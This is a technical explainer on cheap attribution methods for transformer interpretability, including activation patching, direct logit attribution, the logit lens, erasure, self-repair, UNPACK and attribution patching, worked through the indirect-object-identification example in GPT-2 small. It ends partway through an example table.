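# Cheap attribution methods for finding which transformer components drive a prediction

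## What a transformer adds up, and why testing every part is expensive

Component attribution scores each part of a neural network by how much it contributed to a particular output. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations. For a language model, the output is a prediction of the next word, and the parts may be a few dozen layers or several million neurons, depending on how finely one divides the model.

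The most trusted way to score a part is to change it, run the model again and measure how the prediction changes. This takes one run per part. Other methods can score every part from a handful of runs because a transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models, builds its prediction from a long sum.

### From tokens to logits

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" as a worked example. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and interpretability researchers still use as a standard test model, receives the 13 words and the comma as 14 tokens. Researchers usually put a start-of-text marker in front, which makes 15.

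For each token the model looks up a learned vector, the embedding, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The result, 768 numbers long in GPT-2 small, is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. The stream then passes through the model's layers, of which GPT-2 small has twelve. Each layer contains an attention block followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, and each block computes a vector from the current stream and adds it back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that the residual stream at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the earlier layers.

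Attention blocks move information between positions. Each consists of several attention heads that run in parallel; GPT-2 small has twelve per layer, so 144 in all. A head multiplies the stream at every position by three learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. To compute its output at position i, it takes the dot product of the query at i with the key at each position j up to and including i, and turns these scores into attention weights, positive numbers that sum to one. It then averages the values with those weights and multiplies the average by an output matrix:

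attention weight a(i, j) = softmax over j of [ query(i) · key(j) / √d ]

head output at i = [ Σ a(i, j) × value(j) ] × output matrix

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. The queries and keys determine which positions a head attends to, and the values determine what it copies from them. Because no head attends to later positions, changing a token cannot alter the residual stream at earlier positions.

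An MLP block works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the stream's numbers and passes it through a non-linear function to produce a single activation. That activation multiplies the neuron's fixed output vector, and the block's output is the sum of the resulting vectors. Elhage and colleagues note that an MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. GPT-2 small therefore has 3,072 neurons per layer, or 36,864 in the whole model.

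Before each block, and once more at the end, the model applies layer normalisation: it subtracts the mean of the stream's numbers, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned rescaling. The last step is the unembedding matrix, which has one column for every token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a token's column with the final stream at the last position is that token's logit. A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

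probability(w) = exp(logit(w)) / Σ exp(logit(v)), summing over all tokens v

Since the final stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, the logit splits into one term per component. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it out in this form. With u(w) for the unembedding column of token w, and every vector taken at the last position:

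logit(w) = u(w) · embedding + Σ u(w) · (head output) + Σ u(w) · (MLP output)

Layer normalisation complicates this split slightly. Its divisor depends on the whole residual stream, so the split is exact only if we hold the divisor at its value from that run.

A forward pass computes logits from tokens. A backward pass starts from a single number computed from the logits and applies the chain rule back through the layers, giving the gradient of that number with respect to every activation along the way. Each gradient measures how fast the number would change if that activation changed slightly. Nanda estimates that a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes.

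### The running example

The sensible continuation of the sentence about the bag is "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) calls this task indirect object identification, or IOI. The model must predict which of the two names in the sentence is not the subject of the last clause. "Mary" is the target and "John" the foil, and the usual metric is the logit difference, the target's logit minus the foil's. Because softmax divides both exponentials by the same total, the logit difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of the target's probability to the foil's.

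In *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the TransformerLens software library, GPT-2 small is given a variant in which John gives "a bottle of milk". It assigns " Mary" a logit of 18.09 and " John" one of 15.35. The difference of 2.74 makes Mary about fifteen times as probable, at 70% compared with 4.5%. Over 100,000 generated sentences, Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of cases.

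They also worked out much of the mechanism, which is largely why later work keeps returning to this task. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has already occurred. Other heads, at the final position, use this signal to direct attention away from "John". The name mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy that name into the output. Including some supporting and opposing heads, the proposed circuit has 26 heads, or 1.1% of all head and token position pairs.

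An intervention also needs a contrast prompt, which changes the answer and as little else as possible. In this example, the contrast prompt changes only the second "John" to "Mary", so that Mary gives the bag and the correct continuation becomes "John". With "shops" in place of "store", the logit difference (Mary minus John) measured with TransformerLens is 3.34 on the clean prompt and −3.20 on the contrast prompt.

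### Activation patching

Activation patching measures a component's effect by replacing its activation on one prompt with its activation on the other. In the running example, this works as follows.

1. Run the model on the contrast prompt and store every activation.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and record the metric, here the logit difference.
3. Choose one component at one position, such as a particular head's output at the final "to".
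4. Run the clean prompt again, but when the computation reaches that component, overwrite its activation with the stored one. Let all later layers recompute from the altered value.
5. Record the metric again and subtract the value from step 2.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for the next component.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, give the effect of a single patch as a formula. Write x for the clean prompt, x′ for the contrast prompt, M for the model, m for the metric and c(x′) for the activation of component c on the contrast prompt. Then

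effect(c) = m( M(x | do(c ← c(x′))) ) − m( M(x) )

where "do" marks the forced replacement. For a whole task they average this over many prompt pairs, and they rank components by the absolute value of the average. A patch that carried the entire difference between the two "shops" prompts would move the metric from 3.34 to −3.20, an effect of −6.54. Most patches move it hardly at all. A component that behaves identically on both prompts has an effect of exactly zero, however much the prediction depends on it, so the choice of contrast prompt decides what patching can find.

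One can also patch in the opposite direction, putting clean activations into the contrast run to see which restore the original answer. TransformerLens does this for the residual stream at every layer and position. In the early layers, restoring the stream at the second name recovers nearly all of the logit difference. Around layers 7 and 8, the position that matters most shifts to the final token, as one would expect if heads in those layers move the information there.

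Patching in the two directions can give different results. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider a behaviour that requires two components together. Patching contrast activations into either component in the clean run breaks the behaviour, so this direction finds both. Restoring only one of them in the contrast run does not bring the behaviour back. If either component would suffice alone, only restoration finds the pair.

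### Direct and total effect

All later layers recompute after a patch, so the measured effect includes their responses. Suppose an attention head A feeds into a later MLP block B, and both feed into the output C. Patching A changes the input to B, B's contribution to C, and A's own contribution to C. The resulting change in the metric is A's total effect. A's direct effect is the change that would follow if only A's own contribution to C changed, while B behaved as in the clean run.

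The direct and total effects can differ greatly in either direction. Suppose that replacing A's output lowers the logit difference by 2.0 along the direct arrow, and that B responds by raising it by 1.4. The total effect is then only −0.6. Such compensation occurs in real models. Wang and colleagues found backup name mover heads, which copy the correct name only after the regular name movers are knocked out. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which compensation offset about 70% of the lost component's contribution, the same proportion as in this example.

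A component can also have a large total effect but no direct effect. The model computes its next-token logits from the final position alone, so a component's output at an earlier position can affect them only through components in later layers. In IOI, the heads that detect the repeated "John" act at the second "John", so their direct effect is zero even though the task depends on them.

Ordinary patching does not show whether A affects C through B, or affects C directly while B only adjusts the strength of the signal. Wang and colleagues devised path patching to distinguish these cases by substituting the contrast activation only along chosen paths. They counted a head's influence as direct if it passed through no other attention head, even if it passed through MLP blocks. The sum of logit terms captures direct influence in the stricter sense, with no component in between.

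A single forward pass is enough to compute every component's direct effect, in the strict sense, because it supplies all the terms of that sum. Kramár and colleagues observe that anyone who wants only direct effects therefore doesn't need fast approximations, but that direct effects miss components that affect the prediction only through later components. Total effects include these contributions but take a lot of compute to measure.

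### The price of testing everything

Activation patching takes one forward pass for each component, at each position, for each prompt pair. On the running example with GPT-2 small, patching 144 heads at 15 positions would take 2,160 passes. The first ten positions can be skipped because the prompts, and therefore the activations, are identical before the second name. That leaves 720 passes for the heads, which is manageable, but patching every neuron at the remaining five positions would take 184,320.

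Larger models and longer prompts require many more forward passes. Nanda calculated the number for GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers and a 1,600-dimensional stream. Patching each head at each position on a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects together by multiplying activation differences by gradients. It needs two forward passes and one backward pass, which take roughly as much compute as four forward passes, so it uses about 30,000 times less compute.

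Kramár and colleagues report that a 1,024-token prompt has 2.7 billion neuron nodes in Chinchilla 70B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, where a node is one neuron at one position. This matches the architecture listed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Chinchilla has 80 layers and a stream of 8,192 dimensions, with MLP blocks four times as wide, which gives 80 × 32,768 × 1,024, or 2.68 billion nodes. Each node would need its own forward pass for every pair of prompts, and even the cut-down version of IOI that Kramár and colleagues used as a test, with six names, has 120 pairs.

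Measured times show the same gap, though it is smaller. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) patched all 14,336 neurons in single layers of Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model. On IOI this took 125 seconds per layer, compared with 0.29 seconds for attribution patching. On two other tasks, fact completion and subject-verb agreement, it took 53 and 69 seconds.

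Nanda concedes that such comparisons somewhat overstate the advantage of approximate methods, because researchers don't have to patch every component separately. They can patch a head at all positions together and separate the positions only for heads that matter, or begin with whole layers. Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend starting with these larger groups. This works only if the effects within a group roughly add up. If two neurons in a layer push the logit difference in opposite directions, their effects can cancel, and patching the whole layer can miss both. For small models and short prompts, coarse-to-fine patching is often enough, and an approximation gains little. Approximation is mainly useful for testing heads and neurons in large models.

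### Screening first, then verifying

The fast scores can narrow down which components to test with activation patching, instead of replacing it. Kramár and colleagues score every component with the fast method, sort by the absolute size of the estimate, and then patch the components one at a time from the top of the list. They call the last stage verification. Nanda recommends the same use, and describes attribution patching as a way to generate hypotheses that stricter tests should then examine. A researcher who wants the twenty or so components that matter most may need only a few hundred exact patches instead of millions.

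Under this procedure, false negatives are much harder to catch than false positives. A false positive is a component that the fast method ranks high although its true effect is small. It takes up a place on the short list, but one forward pass is enough to reveal the error. A false negative is a component with a large true effect and a low estimate, so it never reaches the short list and is never tested. Suppose the component with the fifth-largest effect in the model comes 50,000th in the estimated ranking. A researcher who checks the top 500 will miss it and can't tell from those results that anything is missing. Finding it by working down the list would take 50,000 forward passes. Since no one knows in advance how far down such a component is, the only way to be sure of finding it is to test every component, which the fast method was meant to avoid.

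For this reason, Kramár and colleagues judge a method by how many forward passes it needs to find and verify the components with the K largest true effects, rather than by its average error. The count includes estimation, and they report it for various values of K. A method can misjudge the size of most effects and still do well on this measure, as long as it ranks the important components near the top.

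The argument holds only if the fast scores are verified. If someone publishes them as they stand or averages them over a dataset, the result includes their false positives and errors in size. Verification by exact patching can also miss important heads. When backup heads compensate for a patched name mover, the exact total effect is small, so the patch confirms a low score for a head that contributes heavily to the prediction in the unpatched model.

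## Evidence from one forward pass: each component's direct contribution

Direct logit attribution (DLA) scores a component by the term it adds to the model's output. It needs only one forward pass to get these terms and one dot product per component.

### Deriving the scores

At the last token position, write the final residual stream r as

r = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

where one term is the embedding and the others are the outputs of attention heads and MLP blocks. Write σ for the divisor in the final layer normalisation and γ for the learned vector that rescales the entries. The normalisation also adds a learned bias. With σ held at its value from this run, the logit difference between target T and foil F splits exactly:

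d = γ ⊙ [ u(T) − u(F) ], minus the mean of its own entries

logit(T) − logit(F) = Σ (cₖ · d) / σ + constant

Here ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and u(w) is again token w's unembedding column. The normalisation subtracts r's mean from r, and subtracting d's mean from d has the same effect on the dot product. The constant comes from the learned bias and is the same for every prompt, so it belongs to no component. Component k's score is (cₖ · d) / σ. A component with a positive score pushes the prediction towards the target, and one with a negative score pushes it towards the foil.

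The logit of a single token splits in the same way, with u(T) in place of the difference. The scores then include contributions that shift every token's logit by the same amount, which softmax cancels. GPT-2's raw target logit is around −100, and most of that is this shared offset. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, therefore subtract the vocabulary's average unembedding vector from u(T). A comparison of two tokens doesn't need this correction, because subtracting one logit from the other removes the offset.

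A toy model with a two-dimensional residual stream shows the arithmetic. Let d be (1, −1) and σ be 2, and ignore the constant.

| Component | Output | Dot product with (1, −1) | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Attention head | (2, −1) | 3 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| MLP block | (0, 2) | −2 | −1.0 | 1.0 |

The three outputs add up to (3, 1). Its dot product with (1, −1) is 2, so the logit difference is 1, which is also the sum of the scores. The head contributes most to the target, and the MLP block pushes the prediction towards the foil. A component that wrote (5, 5) would score zero despite its long output vector, even if later components depended on it.

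### From layers to heads, source positions and neurons

The sum can be as fine as the analysis requires. Elhage and colleagues show that an attention block's output matrix divides into one slice per head, so the block's output is the sum of its heads' outputs and its score is the sum of their scores. A head's output is in turn a weighted sum over the positions it attends to, and an MLP block's output is a sum over neurons. This gives two further formulas:

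score of source position j in a head = a(i, j) × [ value(j) × output matrix ] · d / σ

score of a neuron = activation × (output vector · d) / σ

For a name mover head in the bag sentence, the first formula splits the head's contribution into what it copies from "Mary" and what it copies from the other 14 positions. The second formula takes especially little compute because a neuron's output vector never changes, so one can compute its dot product with d once and multiply it by the neuron's activation on each prompt.

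As with patching, effects of opposite sign can cancel within a group, so a block may have a small score even when some of its neurons have large ones. Summary statistics also depend on which unit is scored. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), attention's apparent share of the credit rose by two thirds when the count used whole heads instead of the 64 channels inside each head.

### The logit lens as a running total

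The last column of the table is a running total of the scores, in the order the components act. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, does much the same for a full-size model. *MicroLens* (2026) defines it as applying the final normalisation and the unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the result as the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing.

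If the lens uses the final σ at every layer, the change in its logit difference across a layer equals that layer's DLA score. The standard lens recomputes σ from each intermediate vector, so apart from the constant, its readings match the running total only up to a factor that varies by layer.

The lens often works poorly in early layers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as highly informative for the final third of a network but prone to producing gibberish near the start, where the stream may hold positional information at right angles to the unembedding. The tuned lens tries to fix this by training a separate linear map (plus an offset) for each layer to reproduce the model's final output distribution. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) points out that this training biases the readings towards the eventual answer and away from intermediate results. The Jacobian lens instead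 uses derivatives averaged over many texts to estimate how a change at one layer would affect a late one.

Like the plain logit lens, DLA measures early and late outputs against the same direction d, so an early component can score close to zero even if it writes information that later layers translate into the answer. A clear reading also doesn't prove that the model uses what the lens decodes. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) treats such readings as evidence about representation only, and pairs them with interventions on the same residual vectors.

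### Studies that used the scores as a guide

In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer to solve sudoku puzzles. Each of its 729 main tokens places one digit in one cell, and the model fills 98.4% of cells correctly. Some heads in the middle layers attend mostly to a single box or to a band of rows or columns. DLA suggested that these heads lower the logits for placing a digit elsewhere in a column that already contains it, and raise the logits for placing it in a column that doesn't.

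If that reading is right, removing such a head should make illegal placements more likely in its own region and nowhere else. Kniazev and Fijalkow tested this by mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over many puzzles (here 1,280). For three heads, the logits of illegal placements in the head's own region rose by 0.94, 1.43 and 1.69. They fell by 0.11 to 0.22 in comparable regions outside the head's specialty. This confirmed the direction and location of the effect that DLA had indicated.

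The same study applied DLA to single neurons. In the last MLP block, 91 neurons fire when a particular cell has only one possible digit left. Their output vectors raise the logits of all nine digits for that cell by 3.00 on average and barely affect other empty cells. The logit lens shows that the correct digit already ranks first among the cell's nine in 98.8% of cases before the last MLP block, so the neurons make the model more likely to fill that cell but don't determine the digit. Comparing the correct digit's logit with that of a foil from the same cell would have cancelled almost all of their contribution.

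Removing the neurons for one cell lowered the correct digit's logit by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59. The logit change is nearly four times the 3.00 from the DLA calculation. Much of the gap probably arises because that calculation uses the neurons' output weights but leaves out their activations on these puzzles, which may be well above 1.

Konda's *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) used DLA to choose which component to study. Konda trained 50 small two-layer transformers to classify elliptic curves by rank, using a sequence of 128 numbers derived from each curve. An elliptic curve is a cubic equation, and its rank, here 0 or 1, is the number of independent rational solutions of infinite order it has. Averaged over the 50 models, the direct contribution of the second layer's MLP block was 3.2 times that of the first layer's MLP block and 7.5 times that of a typical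 head. Konda then examined that block's 512 neurons and found 20 whose activations almost suffice to predict the rank. A simple classifier trained on them reached an AUC of 0.992. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is chance.

Neurons' output weights proved a poor guide to which neurons matter. Konda ranked neurons by how strongly their weights connect them to the logit difference, and the top five together separated the two classes no better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.50. A neuron with large weights still shifts the logit difference by a similar amount on every curve if its activation hardly differs between the classes. The 20 useful neurons push almost entirely towards rank 0. Their combined contribution in that direction averages 9.71 on rank-0 curves and 1.19 on rank-1 curves, so the model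 signals rank 1 mainly through the absence of this push. DLA on a rank-1 curve alone would reveal little of this, because it doesn't score missing contributions.

A third use is deciding where to intervene. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied prompts in which a system instruction such as "answer in English" conflicts with a user's request for French. From one pass over the prompt, they computed each head's contribution to the model's top next token and split it by source position into a system part and a user part. Where the user part was larger, they multiplied the head's value vectors by 3.5 at the system instruction and by 0.25 at the user's request. On models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, compliance with the system instruction rose from below 18% to between 70% and 92%.

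The choice of heads explains little of that gain. Applying the same edit to every head of Llama-3.1-8B worked slightly better, with 83.9% compliance on the simplest prompts, compared with 83.5% for the heads selected by DLA. Editing only the selected heads had fewer side effects, with the output degenerating into repetition in 0.02% of cases, compared with 0.29% when Zeng and colleagues edited all heads.

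### What the direct path leaves out

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) found that some late heads in Google's Gemma model score zero because DLA covers only the direct path, yet removing them changes the lead of the model's chosen answer. A better projection would not easily recover such indirect effects. According to *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026), if a head's output lines up with the answer only after an MLP block has transformed it, no linear readout of the stream at the head's own layer will detect it.

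Counting only direct effects also skews rankings towards the end of the network, where outputs project more directly onto the unembedding. *Through the Looking Glass* found that the later half of one model's layers received about twice as much direct credit as the earlier half. Yet removing the 16 highest-scoring components from the later half changed 32% of predictions, only slightly more than the 29% changed by removing the top 16 from the earlier half.

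### Erasure

A component's high score on the direct path can mislead if a later component removes what the first one wrote. A model has far more neurons and heads than its residual stream has dimensions, so Elhage and colleagues conjectured that some components free up space by reading a vector and writing its negative.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a model with four layers and eight heads per layer. To follow a head's output b through the network, they measured how much of it remains in a later residual vector a:

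projection ratio = (a · b) / (b · b)

A ratio of 1 means the output is fully present, and 0 means it is gone. For one head in the first layer, the ratio was about 1 until the end of the second layer and fell to 0.12 after the attention block of the third. Six of the eight heads in that block wrote in the direction opposite to the early head's output and together erased about 91% of it. When Janiak and colleagues removed the early head's output from the value inputs of these six heads, the ratio stayed at 0.91. The six heads were therefore responding to the early head's output rather than writing the opposite vector by coincidence.

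DLA scores still add up correctly here. If the early head scores +1.0 and the eraser −0.6, their combined contribution is 0.4. But neither score alone is evidence that the head plays a role in the prediction. On ordinary text, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the early head's apparent contribution to the difference between the top two tokens.

Janiak and colleagues also built prompts on which DLA makes the early head look important when it isn't. For "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model's logit for "bottom" is 1.07 higher than its logit for "top", and DLA attributes a sizeable share of that difference to the early head. They then gave the head 300 samples of unrelated text and compared the same two tokens. Its score hardly changed, so the head was not using the cupboard sentence to favour "bottom". The scores of other high-ranking heads changed sharply under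 the same test.

Erasure is hard to spot from a list of DLA scores. In the preprint of the same study, Dao, Lau and colleagues (2023) found a correlation of only −0.16 between the early head's scores and the full scores of the six erasing heads, perhaps because the erasing heads also do many other things. The researchers found a strong negative correlation (about −0.7 in both versions of the study) only after isolating the part of those heads' output that depends on the early head.

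All of this evidence comes from one head in one small model, and it is not known how common such erasure is in large models. Still, the remedies that Janiak and colleagues recommend take little work. They suggest averaging over prompts with different correct answers, so that a constant push towards "bottom" cancels out, and checking high-scoring components by activation patching.

### The normalisation scale

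DLA holds σ fixed, but σ depends on the whole residual stream, so removing one component also changes the contributions of all the others. Suppose that removing the MLP block from the toy model reduces σ from 2 to 1.6. The remaining outputs add up to (3, −1), whose dot product with (1, −1) is 4, so the logit difference rises from 1 to 2.5. The block's true direct effect is therefore −1.5, whereas DLA gives −1.

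Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the general formula for replacing a head's output when nothing else responds. With S and S′ for the divisor before and after the replacement,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's DLA score

The first term is proportional to the entire logit, so a small change in the divisor can matter when the logit is large, but it matters less for a logit difference. In the milk sentence from the TransformerLens tutorial, " Mary" has a logit of 18.09 and leads " John" by 2.74. If the divisor shrinks so that S/S′ is 1.02, the first term is 0.36 for Mary's logit and 0.05 for the difference.

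Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the error in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* by comparing DLA with the true direct effect of every attention head in GPT-2 small. They obtained the true effect by subtracting a head's output from the final residual stream, recomputing the normalisation and measuring the change in the correct token's logit. Over 1,000 text sequences, DLA's average error was 49% of the average size of the true effect (95% confidence interval: 30% to 66%).

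Baroni and colleagues repeated the comparison on a version of GPT-2 without the varying divisor. To make it, they took the trained GPT-2, replaced σ with a constant in one normalisation step at a time, and fine-tuned the model in between so that it could adapt. In this version the error was exactly zero, as the algebra requires. A control model that was fine-tuned similarly but kept its normalisation had an error of 58%, so fine-tuning alone did not remove the error. Removing normalisation did not make attribution patching more accurate.

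Baroni and colleagues measured errors in the size of heads' direct effects on a single token's logit. They didn't test how much the order of the heads changed, so an error of 49% doesn't mean that DLA ranks half the heads wrongly. Calculating the exact direct effect also takes little compute. The component outputs and the final stream are already in memory, so the calculation repeats only the last normalisation and the dot product for each component.

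The constant-divisor models are less useful as substitutes. They predict text almost as well as the originals, but their internals are similar but not identical, so a score that is exact in the modified model is only approximate for GPT-2.

### Self-repair

When researchers remove a component, the prediction often changes less than the component's DLA score implies, an effect they call self-repair. The backup name movers in the IOI circuit are one example. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes another, in which removing an entire attention layer causes a different layer to compensate for part of the loss.

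Rushing and Nanda measure self-repair as the actual change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the removed head's direct effect. If a head loses its entire direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, or 60% of the lost direct effect. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured the resulting changes over a million tokens for models in Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes.

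Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but its size varied between heads and, for the same head, varied widely from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda reject a rule such as "late heads are 70% repaired". The 70% that Heimersheim and Nanda cite therefore can't serve as a standard correction for converting DLA scores to patching effects.

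Part of the repair comes from the normalisation scale alone. A head that strongly supports the answer tends to write in the same direction as the rest of the stream. Removing it shortens the stream, so the divisor shrinks and the remaining contributions grow. If the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, then by the formula above, removing the head lowers the logit by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this mechanism. Some of the rest comes from a few MLP neurons, which vary by prompt. These neurons normally counteract the head's output and stop doing so when the head is removed.

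Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this last mechanism accounts for most of what researchers have called repair. In their view, the compensating components were already opposing the removed one in the intact model, so nothing switches on to fill the gap. They tested this on true-or-false questions in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They moved an important neuron's activation in steps from its value on a true statement to its value on the matching false one, rather than deleting the neuron. At each step they measured how much a later neuron or other small unit contributed to the model's answer. That contribution should change in proportion to the shift if the later unit was already opposing the neuron, but stay flat and then jump if the unit is a backup that switches on only after a failure.

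The responses were close to linear. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those moved against the important neuron. Lines fitted at three steps predicted the steps in between with a typical error of 9% of the unit's range. Ahmad and colleagues had chosen the units because their weights visibly promote or suppress words for true and false, so the count of 52 is little evidence of how common such opposition is in general. On IOI in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same pattern, and all seven were opponents. Renormalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less than the 30% Rushing and Nanda found. Ahmad and colleagues' figure is for selected units on one task and Rushing and Nanda's is for whole heads on general text, so neither refutes the other.

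The disagreement affects what DLA can show. Suppose again that removing component A takes away 2.0 and that B's response restores 1.4. If B was already opposing A by writing directly to the output, it scores −1.4 in the intact model, and DLA can detect it without an intervention. If B is a true backup, that −1.4 is absent from the intact run, and only an intervention can expose B. The available tests suggest that single interventions are also a poor way to find backups. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), removing heads one at a time from GPT-2 small ranked the eight known IOI backups only slightly above other heads, with an AUC of 0.60. The AUC rose to 0.94 when heads were ranked by how much their importance grew after the three main name movers were removed.

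### Contribution and causal effect in UNPACK

Chen and colleagues' UNPACK method extends direct logit attribution backwards through the network without patching or gradients.

1. Run the model once, and give each component its DLA score as starting credit.
2. Divide a head's credit among the positions it attended to, and an MLP block's credit among its neurons, according to how much each supplied along the relevant direction.
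3. Pass each share back to the earlier components that produced it. For a head, equal thirds go to the components that built its query, its key and its value.
4. Repeat until all the credit reaches the embeddings.

UNPACK keeps the attention weights and neuron activations at their forward-pass values throughout. A component with no direct score can therefore still receive credit for what it passed to other components. When positive and negative shares nearly cancel, dividing by their sum would make the credit far too large, so UNPACK sets a lower limit on the divisor. In a small test without that limit, its scores for input tokens were no better than chance.

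On IOI, UNPACK recovered much of the known circuit. Starting from the name movers, it consistently ranked the heads that steer attention away from "John" as the strongest influence on the name movers' queries, the route Wang and colleagues had established by path patching. Chen and colleagues had to leave the first layer out of the ranking to get this result, because its heads received a lot of credit on every prompt.

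They interpret this as the difference between contribution and causal effect. A component may add a large, roughly constant amount to the computation on every prompt without doing anything specific to the task. To separate the two, they compared IOI prompts with control prompts containing three different names, so that no name repeats. They propose that components that matter for the task lose credit on the controls, while constant-like components keep it. For example, a head in the fourth layer that detects the repeated name supplied 4.4% of the credit reaching the heads it feeds on IOI prompts, but only 0.2% on the controls. One first-layer head supplied 13.9% on IOI prompts and 14.4% on the controls.

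The signature is suggestive but doesn't cleanly separate circuit components from the rest. In the third to seventh layers, components from the known circuit appeared among the relevant inputs 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the controls. In the next two layers the drop was only about 15 points, while components outside the circuit showed drops of up to 19. The signature fails altogether in the first layer, where two of the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as detecting the repeated name appeared on nearly every control prompt, so they would be classed as background.

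It also requires a control prompt that removes the task but leaves the rest of the sentence intact. Chen and colleagues had no such prompt for their other test, in which GPT-2 completes a phrase such as "lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. They could still use UNPACK to trace contributions back through the network, but couldn't separate the constant ones from those specific to the task.

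## Evidence from one gradient: estimating every patch at once

Attribution patching (AtP) estimates the total effects that direct logit attribution misses, without a separate forward pass for each component. It computes the gradient of the metric with respect to each component's activation and assumes that this gradient stays constant all the way to the patched value.

### Deriving the estimate

Let a be a component's activation on the clean prompt and a′ its activation on the contrast prompt. Suppose we run the clean prompt but force that activation to some value z and let all later layers recompute. The metric then depends only on z, so we can write it as f(z). Activation patching measures f(a′) − f(a). AtP replaces this with a first-order Taylor approximation:

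f(a′) − f(a) ≈ Σ (a′ᵢ − aᵢ) × ∂f/∂zᵢ, with every derivative evaluated at z = a

The sum runs over the entries of the activation. A neuron at one position has a single entry, while a head's output in GPT-2 small has 768. To score every component:

1. Run the contrast prompt and store every activation.
2. Run the clean prompt, store every activation and compute the metric.
3. Run a backward pass from the metric and store its gradient with respect to every activation.
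4. For each component, subtract the clean activation from the contrast activation, multiply the result by the gradient entry by entry, and add up the products.

Only step 4 is repeated, and it involves no further runs of the model. One backward pass is enough because all the derivatives are evaluated on the same unpatched run.

By the chain rule, each derivative includes every route from the component to the output, so AtP estimates a total effect. A head that acts at the second "John" has a DLA score of zero but can have a large AtP score. The two methods nearly agree on the last MLP block, which has no later components to act through. If the metric is the logit difference and we hold the final normalisation's divisor fixed, the block's AtP score equals the change in its DLA score between the prompts.

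A one-variable example shows the error. Suppose the metric is f(z) = z² and the activation moves from 1 to 1.5. The slope at 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2 × 0.5 = 1.0, but the true change is 2.25 − 1 = 1.25. The missing 0.25 comes from curvature, which a second-order term would capture. If the activation moves only to 1.1, the estimate is 0.20 and the true change is 0.21. The step is five times smaller but the error is 25 times smaller, so AtP is most accurate for small changes.

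### Which prompt supplies the gradient

The gradient always comes from the prompt that receives the patch. Kramár and colleagues insert contrast activations into the clean run, so they compute the gradient on the clean prompt, as in the steps above. Nanda's original version inserts clean activations into the contrast run and computes the gradient on the contrast prompt.

Reversing the direction changes the estimate's size as well as its sign. In the example, going back from 1.5 to 1 starts from a slope of 3, which gives an estimate of −1.5 for a true change of −1.25. This overestimates the size of the change, whereas the forward estimate was too small. Both directions use the same stored activations, so computing both sets of scores takes only one extra backward pass.

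The receiving run has to be a sensible run of the model, but Nanda notes that the inserted activations can be anything, including averages or zeros. With zeros, the difference is −a and no contrast prompt is needed. Nanda tried this on attention weights in IOI, multiplying each weight by its own gradient and choosing the sign so that helpful connections score positive. The scores picked out many of the important heads and filtered out connections with a large weight but little influence on the answer. They also seemed to include heads that help the model predict that a name comes next, which a matched contrast prompt would have held constant.

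### What makes a score large

A component scores high only if its activation differs between the prompts and the metric is sensitive to that activation. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with subject-verb agreement. The verb should be "are" after "The keys on the table" and "is" after "The key on the table". Many neurons may respond differently to "keys" and "key" without affecting the verb. Three neurons might score as follows, using invented numbers.

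| Neuron | Change in activation | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
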